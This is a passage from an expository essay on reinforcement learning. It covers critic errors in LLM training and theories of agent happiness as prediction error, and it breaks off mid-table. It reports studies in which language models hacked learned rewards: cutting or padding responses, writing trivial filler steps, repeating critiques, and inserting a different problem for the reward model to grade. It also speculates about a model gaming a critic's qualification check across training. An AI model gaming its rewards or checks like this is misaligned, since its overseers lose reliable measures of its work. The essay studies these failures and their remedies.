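Their remedy, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates as the target. In the ten-action example with independent errors, a single set of estimates is 1.54 too high, van Hasselt's method is right on average, and TD3's minimum is about 0.05 too low. Real critics share training data, so their errors overlap and cancel less completely. Fujimoto and colleagues preferred underestimates because a policy avoids underrated actions, so those errors don't spread. The minimum also tends to be lower where estimates are noisier,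 which steers the policy towards states where the critics' estimates are reliable. TD3 beat earlier methods on all seven control tasks tested, but *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in reinforcement learning.

An agent that keeps acting gathers experience that can correct such errors, but an agent that learns from a fixed log of past experience gathers none. Its critic must estimate the value of actions missing from the log, and taking the maximum over those estimates favors the ones that are too high. Researchers call this extrapolation error. The usual remedies keep the policy close to the logged actions or lower the estimates for unfamiliar ones.

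### Bootstrapping over thousands of words

For a language model that earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the critic estimates the chance that the text so far will lead to a correct answer. Responses can run to thousands of tokens, so even a λ close to 1 can give the actual reward little weight in an early token's advantage. At λ = 0.99, the final prediction error, which contains that reward, has a weight of only 0.00004 for a token 1,000 places earlier, so almost all of that token's advantage comes from the critic.

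Qi and colleagues tested the effect on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a failure to fit them would suggest a problem with the training method. The method was a variant of PPO that limits how far each token's probability can move in absolute terms. Training was stable at λ = 1 but unstable at λ = 0.99. Restricting the critic's estimates to the range of possible rewards removed the most extreme errors and made training at λ = 0.99 stable.

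The critic's own training target also mattered. When the target included the critic's earlier estimates, the critic soon appeared almost perfect, explaining nearly all the variation in its targets, even while policy training was unstable. It was largely predicting itself. Qi and colleagues therefore trained the critic on actual outcomes and bootstrapped only in the policy's advantages. They also made λ depend on the response length L:

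λ = 1 − 1/(0.4L)

The length-dependent λ gives the final prediction error a weight of about 8% for the first token, whatever the length. With a fixed λ of 0.99, the policy fitted the training problems fastest, but its accuracy on new competition problems peaked early and then fell. Setting λ to 1 avoided the fall but slowed learning, and the length-dependent setting was the best compromise. These results show that critic errors harm training, but not that the policy learned to produce text the critic overrated, since any biased advantage could have had this effect.

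### A frozen critic as the only reward

A clearer test is to stop correcting the critic and train a policy against it. In *Unlocking the Critic* (September 2026), Li, Li and colleagues did this with a method called Reward-Free Policy Optimization. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model and a critic on mathematics problems for 800 steps, using a program that checked the final answers of about 563,000 responses. They then froze the critic and used its estimate at the end of each response as the only reward. The critic also supplied the baseline. Each step took 28% less time because the critic no longer needed training and no program had to check answers.

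Among the responses it was trained on, the critic scored a correct response higher than an incorrect one 96% of the time, or 84% when both answered the same problem. But it also favored short responses more than was justified. Long responses were more often wrong, but even among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.43 between length and score.

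When the critic's raw score was the reward, the policy learned to stop reasoning. Responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps. The gap between the critic's average score and the true success rate grew from 0.19 to 0.70, while accuracy on new problems fell by 17 points. By step 230, accuracy had fallen by 32 points. This run used an earlier policy and critic. A repeat with the final policy and critic also failed, with responses 35% shorter after 87 steps.

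Li and colleagues then estimated how the score changed with length among responses with the same outcome, and subtracted that effect from the score. They varied the strength of this correction. In the table, strength is the spread of the correction among responses to the same problem, as a share of the score gap between correct and incorrect ones. Accuracy is on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, where the starting policy scored 21.2%.

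| Correction strength | Change in response length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

Without the correction, the policy shortened its responses, but a strong correction left another bias, which the policy exploited by lengthening them. The strongest version added up to 0.13 to the reward of a long response and took 0.11 from that of a short one. By the end of training with that version, 97% of the policy's responses hit the length limit, and the average response gave its answer 68 times, up from about twice at the start.

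The peak of 29.2% was above the 25.0% peak of ordinary PPO with checked answers, so the critic's score did contain useful information. Like the best of ten estimates, the 29.2% peak is probably too high because it is a maximum over noisy measurements. After Li and colleagues corrected for this, the peak was 25.7%, still above the 21.4% to 22.7% of the runs with the final version of the reward.

That final version gives a response a reward of 1 if its corrected score is above 0.5215 and 0 otherwise, so pushing a score further above the threshold earns no extra reward. On the 512 responses used to set the threshold, this rule agreed with the answer checker 93.4% of the time. Three runs with the rule lasted 310 to 378 steps, and average response length stayed within 13% of its starting value. One of them averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks at step 300, against 41.8% for PPO with checked answers.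 The starting policy scored 40.0%, so neither method had gained much, and the comparison is better evidence that training was stable than that the two methods learn equally well.

Both parts of the remedy were necessary. In a run with a threshold but no length correction, responses became 20% shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by 4 points. Even with both parts, some inflation remained. The share of responses that earned the reward exceeded the share that were correct by 0.5 to 1 point at the start and by 4.5 to 5.4 points by step 300. The critic still ranked responses as well as before, so Li and colleagues attribute the gap to a threshold that no longer suited the changed policy. Checking answers for a random half of the responses kept the gap to 1.3 points.

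The critic also failed on text unlike its training data. When Li and colleagues cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, only 0.7% of responses finished, and only 21% of those that scored above the threshold were correct. A policy trained on the raw score under this limit went from solving 5.5% of its training problems to 19.3%, but its accuracy when allowed longer responses fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

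### Conditions for trusting a critic

Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, also published in September 2026, reached a more optimistic result with a critic that kept learning. Their method, AC2, takes an earlier attempt at a problem, cuts it at a random point, and has the model write 16 continuations of up to 10,000 tokens each. The critic scores the end of each continuation from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the advantage is that score minus the group's average:

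Aᵢ = v(end of continuation i) − average of v over the group

If a continuation finishes, its real score replaces the critic's estimate. Otherwise, no final reward enters the advantage, as in the λ = 0 setting, where critic errors have their full effect. The difference is that the group average replaces the critic's estimate of the starting point, so an error that affects all 16 endings equally cancels out. The policy can exploit only errors that differ between endings.

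Wen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 5,200 olympiad proof problems and tested it on 60 others. AC2 passed GRPO's best score of 18.5% with 2.5 times less computation for generating text, and later reached 20.57%.

Wen and colleagues used the critic only on problems where they had evidence that it was accurate. Its average error over the last five steps had to be below 0.20, its latest error on that problem had to be below 0.18, and the model had to have produced at least one correct proof of the problem. Until then, the model completed every continuation and learned from the real scores. After a problem qualified, the model still completed a quarter of its continuations, so that Wen and colleagues could keep checking the critic and training it on real outcomes. When a correct proof was available, they also showed it to the critic, which lowered the critic's error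 at all four points they measured.

| Version | Score on the test problems |
| --- | --- |
| AC2 | Peak of 20.57% |
| GRPO | Peak of 18.50% |
| AC2 without the checks on qualified problems | Peak of 18.66%, less stable |
| AC2 with continuations of 2,000 tokens | Peak of 16.62%, then 13.57% twenty steps later |

The problem-by-problem test mattered most early in training. One version without it used the critic for every problem once the critic's average error was low enough, and its score fell from 13.56% to 13.10% between steps 30 and 40. A comparable run that kept the test had reached 15.33% by step 40, when only 18% of its sampled problems passed the test.

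The long continuations give the critic more to judge, which could make its scores more accurate. Li and colleagues' critic ranked attempts at the same problem no better than chance after 512 tokens, but ranked 84% of pairs correctly after 4,096. With short continuations, differences between the critic's scores may be mostly error. The AC2 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the 2,000-token version also changed where the earlier attempts could be cut.

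The critic's scores fell relative to the real outcomes during training, whereas they should have risen increasingly above them if the policy had been learning to reach overrated text. On problems that had qualified, the group averages were 0.112 too high at step 40, 0.008 too high at step 57, and then 0.031 and 0.041 too low at steps 80 and 160. A bug had disabled the requirement for a correct proof until step 42, which may help explain the early excess, although the critic was also improving and the measurements used different problems each time. This is good evidence against growing exploitation in this run, but the run covers one small model over about 200 steps, and the method must revisit the same problems repeatedly to determine where its critic is reliable.

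### Rewards for each step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Unlike a critic, it evaluates the work already written instead of predicting the outcome, but a policy can exploit its errors in the same way. Adding up the scores creates another problem, because any step with a positive score raises the total, whether or not it helps.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with PPO. Rewarding only correct answers raised its accuracy on a standard test from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added the step scores to this reward, accuracy fell to 11.2% after the first pass through the data. The model had learned to write long strings of trivial steps, some just a single word or an emoji. In one example, filler steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but the response's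 step scores totaled 146.

One of their fixes, called Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The last step gets no step reward, because the reward for a correct answer covers it, and the second-to-last gets its full score as its reward. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their rewards are 0.1, 0.8 and 0, which add up to 0.9. Inserting two filler steps with scores of 0.15 before the last step changes the rewards to 0.1, 0.65, 0, 0.15 and 0, but the total stays at 0.9 because the intermediate scores cancel. The step rewards from any step before the last onward add up to that step's own score, so they total 0.15 from a filler step, where they might total 0.8 from a sound one.

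The other fix, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so extra steps cannot raise the total. Accuracy was 30.7% with Delta, 30.3% with Clip and 31.4% with both. The fixes prevented the collapse, but adding step scores improved accuracy by less than one point over rewarding correct answers alone.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) bases the reward on the weakest reasoning step, so padding can't raise it. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, summing the step scores instead made training collapse at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training. Planning steps scored well and mistaken calculations scored badly, so the summed scores favoured general planning over attempts at a solution. With the weakest-step rule, accuracy reached 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% from training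 on checked answers alone.

The weakest-step rule delayed exploitation but didn't prevent it. At around step 270, the step rewards rose sharply while the share of correct answers fell. The model had begun to write irrelevant responses such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a step can't depend on whether anything follows, and it gave these responses high scores. Taking the minimum also favors responses with few steps, because they have fewer chances to score badly. Checking the answers to 10% of the problems kept training stable and raised accuracy to 53.3%.

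Cheng and colleagues also found an exploit that came from the baseline itself. In one version, they subtracted the average step reward of the other responses at every step. A response with more steps had more subtracted from it, even if its total reward was the same, so the model learned to put its whole solution into one enormous step. The baseline for each step depended only on other responses, but the total subtraction depended on how many steps the model chose to write, which the proof that a baseline cancels doesn't allow.

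Other ways of combining step scores have produced other exploits. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that broke simple operations into many small steps to raise the share of steps marked correct. When the reward for each step was the number of correct steps divided by the total, models instead wrote a single step, which earned the maximum reward if it was marked correct.

| How the step scores enter the reward | What the model learned to do | Reported by |
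| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of the scores | Add trivial steps | Gao and colleagues |
| Average over the steps, as part of the reward | Split simple operations into many steps | *ScalePRM* |
| Correct steps divided by all steps | Put the whole solution in one step | *ScalePRM* |
| Weakest step | Write something irrelevant or nothing | Cheng and colleagues |

Sometimes an exploit arises because two rewards interact. In *ExpRL* (2026), most responses had at most one step marker after training that combined step scores with a length penalty. The number of steps stayed much more varied in a run without the penalty, although that run used a different model.

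Repetition is a common exploit too, even when the model being trained is itself a judge. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a reward model trained to write critiques like those of human reviewers. Late in training it repeated identical critiques, which raised its score for critiques but lowered its score for reaching the right verdict. The fix was to make the program that compared critiques check for repetition first. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) found that two existing kinds of process reward rose quickly as responses became repetitive and less accurate, while a method that tied each step's reward to the final outcome resisted this.

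### Selection and intent

Ordinary selection is enough to explain these exploits. A model samples many responses, and some happen to be slightly shorter or contain an extra step that the scorer overrates. Their measured advantages are higher, so training makes similar responses more likely, and the next batch contains more extreme versions. Li and colleagues froze the critic in their experiments, so the policy couldn't have manipulated what the critic learned.

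One exploit in *ScalePRM* looks more deliberate. The model added a different problem to its response, and the reward model graded that problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real task fell to almost zero. The model might have done this on purpose because it understood the grading, but it would have received the same reinforcement if it had first added an extra problem by chance, so we can't tell which happened from the scores alone.

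Steering the critic's training would be harder to explain by selection. Under AC2, for example, a problem stays qualified once it has qualified. A model could write predictable proofs until the critic passed the test on that problem, and then write text that the critic overrates. Later updates would reinforce the overrated text but not the proofs that prepared for it, so the model would need to plan across its own training. Wen and colleagues don't report any such behaviour, and the continued checks on a quarter of qualified problems would tend to expose the overrated text.

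## Happiness defined as prediction error

In the training methods described so far, a prediction error sets the size of an update, and the agent has no reason to prefer a high or low error. Daswani and Leike (2015) proposed measuring an agent's happiness by its prediction error in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. If they are right, an agent might be able to make itself happier by expecting less. Their interest was partly ethical, since anyone who thinks algorithms might suffer needs a way to tell when they do. They left aside whether any agent consciously feels its happiness.

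### Payout, good news, luck and pessimism

Reward seems the natural measure of happiness, but Daswani and Leike rejected it. Adding the same constant to every reward gives the agent more reward without changing its problem, because the best actions stay best by the same margin. They wanted a measure that ignores such changes and uses only what the agent knows. Their definition is

happiness = r + γv(h′) − v(h)

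Here h is the agent's history before the step and h′ is its history afterwards. This is the usual prediction error, but it uses histories instead of states so that it also covers environments where the latest observation doesn't contain all the relevant information.

If every reward rises by d, happiness also rises by d at first. Once the agent has learned the new rewards, all its value estimates are higher by d/(1 − γ). The combined effect of the two estimates in the formula is then to subtract d, which returns happiness to its old level. Doubling the rewards eventually doubles happiness, so only its sign is meaningful. Daswani and Leike concede that the numbers can't be used to rank agents. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), a survey, lists several other models that tie happiness to positive prediction errors and notes that they too are unaffected by a constant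 shift in rewards.

Daswani and Leike split happiness into two parts, where E is the agent's own expectation:

payout = r − E[r]

good news = γ(v(h′) − E[v(h′)])

In their example, an airline passenger gets a free drink just as the engines fail. The drink is a positive reward, but the engine failure is such bad news that she is unhappy overall.

Each part is the sum of luck and pessimism. Luck is what happened minus the true average, and pessimism is the true average minus what the agent expected. Suppose the delivery agent always takes the highway, which is equally likely to be clear (worth 20 at the next step) or jammed (worth 0). The agent believes the chance of a clear road is only 30%, so with γ = 0.9 it values the fork at 5.4 instead of 9.

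| | Clear | Jam | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luck | +9 | −9 | 0 |
| Pessimism | +3.6 | +3.6 | +3.6 |
| Happiness | +12.6 | −5.4 | +3.6 |

All of this is good or bad news, since the highway gives no immediate reward. Luck averages zero by definition, so the agent's average happiness comes entirely from its pessimism.

### What accurate agents can expect

When an agent's value estimates are correct, its average prediction error after an action equals that action's advantage. Advantages average to zero under the agent's own policy, so its expected happiness is zero. This holds for every policy, even a terrible one, and for every environment, even one with high rewards. Daswani and Leike link this result to the hedonic treadmill, the idea that people return to their usual level of happiness after good or bad events. On their account, this happens because people learn to predict their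 new rewards correctly. The definition doesn't explain why some people's usual level is higher than others'.

The proof requires the estimates to describe the policy that the agent actually follows. Q-learning instead estimates the value of acting optimally, V*, even while the agent sometimes acts at random to explore. No action can be worth more on average than the best one, so

E[r + γV*(h′) | h, a] − V*(h) ≤ 0

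At the fork, the delivery agent can take the side road, worth 13, or the highway, worth 9. If it values the fork at 13, the value of the better road, but picks each road half the time, its expected happiness is 0 on the side road and 9 − 13 = −4 on the highway, an average of −2. If it instead estimated the value of the policy it actually follows, it would value the fork at 11 and its happiness would average 0. Its driving and its rewards would be the same in both cases. Daswani and Leike conclude that SARSA, an algorithm that estimates the value of the policy it follows, is happier on average than Q-learning.

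### The pessimist who stays put

Even if pessimism raises happiness, the most pessimistic agent is not always the happiest. Daswani and Leike show this with an example that has two states and γ = 0.5. In the starting state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or move to the second state for a reward of −1. In the second state, it can stay and receive a reward of 2 at every step. The value of staying in the second state is 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4, so the value of moving there is −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1.

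A pessimist estimates that staying at the start is worth 0 and that entering is worth slightly less, so it never enters, and its happiness is 0 at every step. An optimist estimates that entering is worth slightly more than 0, so it enters. Ignoring the tiny starting estimates, its happiness is −1 on entry and +2 at the next step. If it never updates its estimates, its happiness stays at +2 forever. With a learning rate of 0.1, its happiness falls by 5% per step as its estimate rises towards 4.

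The word "optimist" is misleading here, because this agent thinks the second state is worth almost nothing when its true value is 4. It is optimistic only compared with the agent that stays put, and its happiness after entry comes from underestimating the state it has reached. Two other agents make this clearer, one that starts with correct estimates and one that starts by valuing both entry and the second state at 10.

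| Estimates of entering and of the second state | Choice | Happiness on entry | Happiness one step later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just below 0, about 0 | Stays at the start | none | none |
| Just above 0, about 0 | Enters | −1 | +2, then fading |
| 1 and 4 (correct) | Enters | 0 | 0 |
| 10 and 10 | Enters | −6 | −3, then fading |

All three agents that enter earn the same rewards. The happiest is just optimistic enough to enter and then keeps being surprised by how good the second state is. So pessimism raises happiness in this example, as long as it doesn't change what the agent does.

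### Fixing the estimate at the bottom

An agent can't control its luck, but Daswani and Leike point out that it could change its own learning algorithm to be permanently pessimistic. Suppose it fixes its estimate at the same number c for every history. Then

happiness = r + γc − c = r − (1 − γ)c

If c is below the lowest possible reward divided by (1 − γ), the prediction error is positive at every step. The estimate has to be the same everywhere, because if it is low but varies, moving from a state with a low estimate to one with a much lower estimate can still make the agent unhappy.

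In the two-state example the lowest reward is −1, so c must be below −2. With c = −3, happiness is always r + 1.5. Paying the fee gives +0.5, staying at the start gives +1.5, and collecting the reward of 2 gives +3.5. Lowering c further raises happiness without limit, and c = −1,000 would add 500 to every step. This is an example of writing to the baseline, as described earlier. Because the agent never learns, no later experience undoes it.

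Daswani and Leike object that such an agent would not act sensibly. If it chooses actions by their immediate reward plus the discounted estimate of what follows, it rates every future as equally bad, so only the immediate reward affects its choice. It therefore stays at the start forever instead of accepting a loss of 1 to collect 2 per step.

But this assumes that the agent uses the same estimate to choose its actions and to measure its happiness. Daswani and Leike define an agent as a policy together with a value estimator, without requiring the policy to depend on the estimator. An agent could combine the best policy with an estimate fixed at −3. It would enter the second state, collect every reward and be happy at each step. Because its happiness is its reward plus a constant, the policy that maximises its total discounted reward also maximises its total discounted happiness. A policy-gradient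 learner comes close to this separation, because it stores its policy apart from its critic and a constant baseline cancels out of its average update. The definition therefore allows an agent to be both competent and permanently happy, although permanent pessimism still harms agents that act on their value estimates.

### Would it still be a reinforcement learner?

Daswani and Leike did not pursue the question further. They wrote that an agent that explicitly maximises its own happiness "is no longer a reinforcement learner" and that it makes more sense to fix a learning algorithm and ask which environments would make it happy.

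They are right by definition, since a reinforcement learner's goal is reward and they had just argued that happiness is something else. The remark also explains why an ordinary agent would have no motive to tamper with its estimates. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues, including Daswani, studied agents that can rewrite their own policy or goals. They concluded that this ability is harmless only if the agent predicts the effects of its changes and judges the future by its current goals. One of their examples is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to replace its goal with a function that always returns 1. A program that judged this change by its current goal of winning would predict that it leads to worse chess.

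The same reasoning applies to a reward maximiser that acts on its value estimates. Fixing them at −3 would leave it in the starting state, where it gets no reward, so the change is bad according to its current goal.

However, a designer can still build an agent that maximises happiness by giving an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm the prediction error in place of the reward. The signal it maximises then depends partly on its own estimates. Judging the future by its current goals would not stop this agent from lowering its estimates, because a low estimate serves those goals directly. So the remark answers the question only for agents that maximise reward. What a happiness-maximising agent can gain depends on how prediction errors add up over time, which the next section works out.

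### Ratings from people

Daswani and Leike also wanted their definition to fit human happiness. In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) had 26 people choose 150 times between a sure amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Participants rated their happiness after every two or three choices. They earned £28.51 on average, but their ratings didn't rise significantly (60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the end).

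Rutledge and colleagues modelled each happiness rating as a weighted sum of recent certain rewards, the expected values of recent gambles, and the prediction errors from those gambles' outcomes. On average, an event's influence fell to 61% of its previous level with each further trial. The model explained 47% of the variation in a typical person's ratings.

All three weights were positive, and the weight on prediction errors was larger than the weight on expected values. Daswani and Leike quote weights of 0.35 for expected value and 0.80 for prediction error. A gamble with expected value EV that pays R therefore contributes

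0.35 EV + 0.80 (R − EV) = 0.80 R − 0.45 EV

A high expectation makes people happier while they wait, but it lowers their happiness by a larger amount once they learn the result. If the two effects were the same size, they would cancel out and happiness would depend only on the reward.

Rutledge and colleagues apply this to a flight that is one hour late after the airline warned of a 50% chance of a six-hour delay. If each hour counts as −1 and the alternative was no delay, the expectation is −3 and the prediction error is +2. The total effect is 0.35 × (−3) + 0.80 × 2 = +0.55, compared with −0.80 for the same delay without a warning. But while passengers wait, the effect is −1.05, from the lowered expectation alone, so Rutledge and colleagues think lowering expectations has limited benefits. Their experiment didn't test whether people lower their own expectations, because it showed participants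 the odds on the screen.

A phone game with 18,420 unpaid players showed the same pattern. When Rutledge and colleagues divided the players into 92 groups of 200, all three weights were positive in every group, and expected value had a smaller weight than prediction error in all but one. A preregistered replication by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues (2021), *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, mostly confirmed the original results. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* also reports a larger weight on prediction errors in four gambling datasets, one of them clinical.

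Daswani and Leike tested their own definition on the phone data, after removing 762 players whose ratings never changed. They assumed that players expected future trials to yield the average reward of past ones, and fitted only a discount factor for each player.

| Model of happiness | Mean correlation with ratings | Median r² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction error | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Prediction error, with losses counting more than gains | 0.60 | 0.48 |
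| Rutledge and colleagues' weighted sum | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Recent rewards only | 0.59 | 0.46 |

They call the result inconclusive. The average trial was worth only 5.5 points, while a single trial could gain or lose up to 220, so subtracting the expectation hardly changed the reward. These data therefore can't distinguish happiness as prediction error from happiness as reward.

A smaller experiment by Rutledge and colleagues gives better evidence because they hid the outcomes of half the gambles from the 21 participants, which let them estimate the effects of reward and expectation separately. Happiness ratings rose with the reward and fell with the expected value at the moment of the outcome, as a prediction error requires. Participants were also happier after choosing a promising gamble, which would count as good news under Daswani and Leike's definition, even if they never saw its result.

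In a later study, *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) had 75 people bet on one of two racing cars. Participants could see the prize for each car but had to learn its chance of winning from experience. Their happiness tracked the probability error (the gap between the outcome and the expected chance of winning) much more closely than the reward error (the gap between the points won and the points expected). If someone gives a car an 80% chance and it wins, the probability error is 0.2 whether the prize is 10 points or 90, but the reward error is 2 points for the smaller prize and 18 for the larger. Only the probability error was useful for learning, since prizes were random. The result supports a link between happiness and learning but goes against the specific formula, in which the size of the reward always counts.

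### Agents with expectations and aspirations

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, built agents whose reward includes a comparison with their own expectations. They asked why evolution might have produced creatures that get used to good things and keep wanting more. Their agents were Q-learners that searched a grid for food worth 1, and learned from the subjective reward

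f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q(s, a)) + w₃(r − ρ)

The second term compares the reward with the agent's own estimate, and the third compares it with an aspiration level ρ that the designer sets. Dubey and colleagues treated f as the agent's happiness. They searched for the weights and aspiration level that made each type of agent collect the most food over its lifetime.

| Environment | Reward only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
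| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent can stay on the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Each visit sends the agent elsewhere | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Subtracting expectations helps most when the food moves. With γ = 0.99, a reward-only agent that sits on the food comes to value it at 100, and must unlearn that value when the food disappears. An agent that learns only from r − Q settles at a value of about 0.99, the solution to Q = (1 − Q) + 0.99Q. Its happiness on the food falls from 1 at the first visit to 0.01, but it leaves quickly when the food moves.

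An aspiration level helps because it makes every empty square disappointing, which drives the agent to squares it hasn't tried. Daswani and Leike's point that adding a constant to rewards changes nothing holds for the best policy, but not for how these agents explore, because their estimates start at 0. In a task that never ends, subtracting an aspiration level ρ from every reward has the same effect on a Q-learner's choices as keeping the original rewards and starting all estimates at ρ/(1 − γ). The best aspiration level in the first environment, 0.9, is thus equivalent to a very optimistic starting estimate of 90. Dubey and colleagues report that comparison can't be reduced to optimistic starting estimates. This equivalence shows that it can when the aspiration level is fixed, so their result may depend on which starting values they tried.

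A low aspiration level has the opposite effect. An agent with ρ = −0.1 gets a subjective reward of 0.1 on every empty square. Dubey and colleagues call it deluded, because it is content and will probably never find the food. Its aspiration level is equivalent to a starting estimate of −10, so the agent closely resembles Daswani and Leike's pessimist. Unlike the pessimist, it counts as happy, because its happiness is measured against a low aspiration level instead of its own estimate.

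The agents that collected the most food tended to be moderately unhappy. In one task with constantly changing rewards, an agent whose aspirations kept rising earned 34,609 points, compared with 32,220 for a reward-only agent, while its happiness steadily fell. But when ten options were almost equally good, agents with aspirations earned no more than reward-only agents and were less happy throughout.

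Some of this unhappiness follows from how Dubey and colleagues defined happiness. Their expectation term leaves out the value of the next state, so it compares a single reward with a prediction of all the reward still to come. They note that this makes the term negative in many environments. If the term used the full prediction error, it would average zero for an agent that accurately estimated the value of its own policy.

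None of these agents tried to lower its own expectations. The expectation-only agent's reward depends on its estimates, which it can steer to some extent through its behaviour. But a Q-learner treats each reward as if it came from the environment and doesn't model how its current action will change its later expectations. The designer also chose the weights and the aspiration level. Dubey and colleagues list this as a limitation because it prevented them from studying what an agent would do if it could control its own happiness.

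## Agents that maximise expected prediction error

Dubey and colleagues' agents could not choose what they searched for. In *Subjective functions*, Samuel Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, proposes that an agent choose its own goals by picking the one it expects to bring the most positive prediction error. An agent that tries to maximise prediction error has a motive to keep its expectations low.

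### Choosing goals by expected surprise

In Gershman's setup, a goal is a state of the world. The agent gets a reward of 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. It keeps a separate value estimate for each goal, and alternates between choosing a goal and pursuing it.

An agent that always chose the goal with the highest value would keep picking the nearest one it could reach. After solving a maze, it would stand at the exit collecting rewards, or go back and solve the same maze again. To make the agent lose interest in goals it has mastered, Gershman takes the usual definition of value and replaces the rewards with prediction errors. The result is the expected prediction error:

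U(s₀) = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

The agent uses U both to choose a goal and to choose a policy for reaching it.

Gershman lists several criteria for a good objective of this kind. It should lead the agent to cover many goals without cycling among a few, and to move on quickly after achieving one. It should reuse computations the agent already makes. It should also be hard to game by self-deception, because an agent free to choose its own rewards could declare every state infinitely rewarding and live in "perpetual bliss". Gershman added this last criterion in a revision; it was not in the first version of the paper, from December 2025.

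### Why the intermediate terms cancel

Suppose the value estimate v stays frozen while the agent pursues its goal. The first three terms of the sum are

δ₀ = r₁ + γv(s₁) − v(s₀)

γδ₁ = γr₂ + γ²v(s₂) − γv(s₁)

γ²δ₂ = γ²r₃ + γ³v(s₃) − γ²v(s₂)

When the agent enters a state, the sum gains that state's estimate. When the agent leaves, the sum loses the same amount. Only the rewards and the very first estimate remain, so the total is G − v(s₀), and on average

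U(s₀) = V(s₀) − v(s₀)

This is the true value of the agent's policy minus the initial estimate. Generalized advantage estimation computes the same quantity, on average, when λ = 1.

The delivery agent from the first section illustrates the cancellation. Suppose it values the fork too low, at 5, and the jam too high, at 10, but values the clear stretch correctly, at 20.

| Route | First error | Second error, discounted | Total | Return minus 5 |
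| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side road | +8 | none | +8 | 13 − 5 |
| Highway, clear | +13 | 0 | +13 | 18 − 5 |
| Highway, jam | +4 | −9 | −5 | 0 − 5 |

The jam's overestimated value raises the first prediction error but lowers the second by the same amount. The fork's underestimated value raises the total error equally for every route. The agent therefore can't gain from either wrong estimate by choosing where to drive.

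A reward like this is path-independent, meaning its total depends only on the starting and final levels. Many rewards for progress are path-dependent. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 overview, gives the example of a soccer agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it, let go and touch it again. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews bonuses that avoid this problem because they have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any fixed score for states. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that such bonuses leave the best policies unchanged. A single step in a loop can still earn a positive bonus, but going round the loop can't raise the total. The prediction error is the reward plus a bonus of this form, with the agent's own estimate as the score.

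The same sum limits how much happiness the pessimist that Daswani and Leike imagined can gain from its estimate, which is fixed at −3 for every history. With γ = 0.5, its pessimism adds 1.5 to its happiness at every step. The discounted total of these additions is 1.5/(1 − 0.5) = 3, the amount by which its first estimate falls below zero.

If a task stops after T steps, the term γᵀv(s_T) is left uncancelled, so programmers normally set the value estimate of every final state to zero. Otherwise, an agent whose trip ended on entering the jam would keep the 9 points that the second error cancels in the table.

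Gershman writes that an agent with a perfect estimate will not try to reach states it already knows to be valuable. This is true when the agent chooses between goals, but not when it pursues one. If the estimate at the fork is 13, the value of the best road, then the expected prediction error is 0 for the side road and −4 for the highway, so the agent still takes the side road. It prefers another goal to one it has mastered only if the other goal's expected prediction error is above 0.

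The formula also limits which behaviour the theory can explain. Gershman cites a 1974 experiment in which pigeons chose between certain food and a 50% chance of food. They preferred the gamble when coloured lights signalled in advance whether food was coming, and the certain food when the lights were uninformative. Gershman suggests that the pigeons underrate the gamble, perhaps because of the delay between light and food, which would make its expected prediction error positive. But the lights come between the choice and the food, so their contribution cancels. An informative light can matter only if it makes the pigeon's estimate at the moment of choice lower than an uninformative light would, and the explanation needs a reason for that.

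### When the estimate changes on the way

The prediction errors that the agent adds up normally also train its estimate, so Gershman has to assume that the estimate is frozen or changes slowly while the agent computes them. Without this assumption, the total has an extra term, which follows from the definitions and isn't part of Gershman's argument.

Let vₜ be the estimate in use at step t. The agent enters state sₜ while vₜ₋₁ is in use and leaves it while vₜ is in use, so the two amounts no longer have to match:

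δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = G − v₀(s₀) + Σ γᵗ[vₜ₋₁(sₜ) − vₜ(sₜ)]

The sum on the right starts at t = 1. Each bracketed term is how much a state's estimate falls between the agent's arrival in that state and its departure.

Suppose an agent moves from a state it values at 9 to one it values at 10, and the episode then ends without reward. With γ = 0.9, the first prediction error is 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 and the second is −10.

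| | Error on arrival | Error on departure, discounted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
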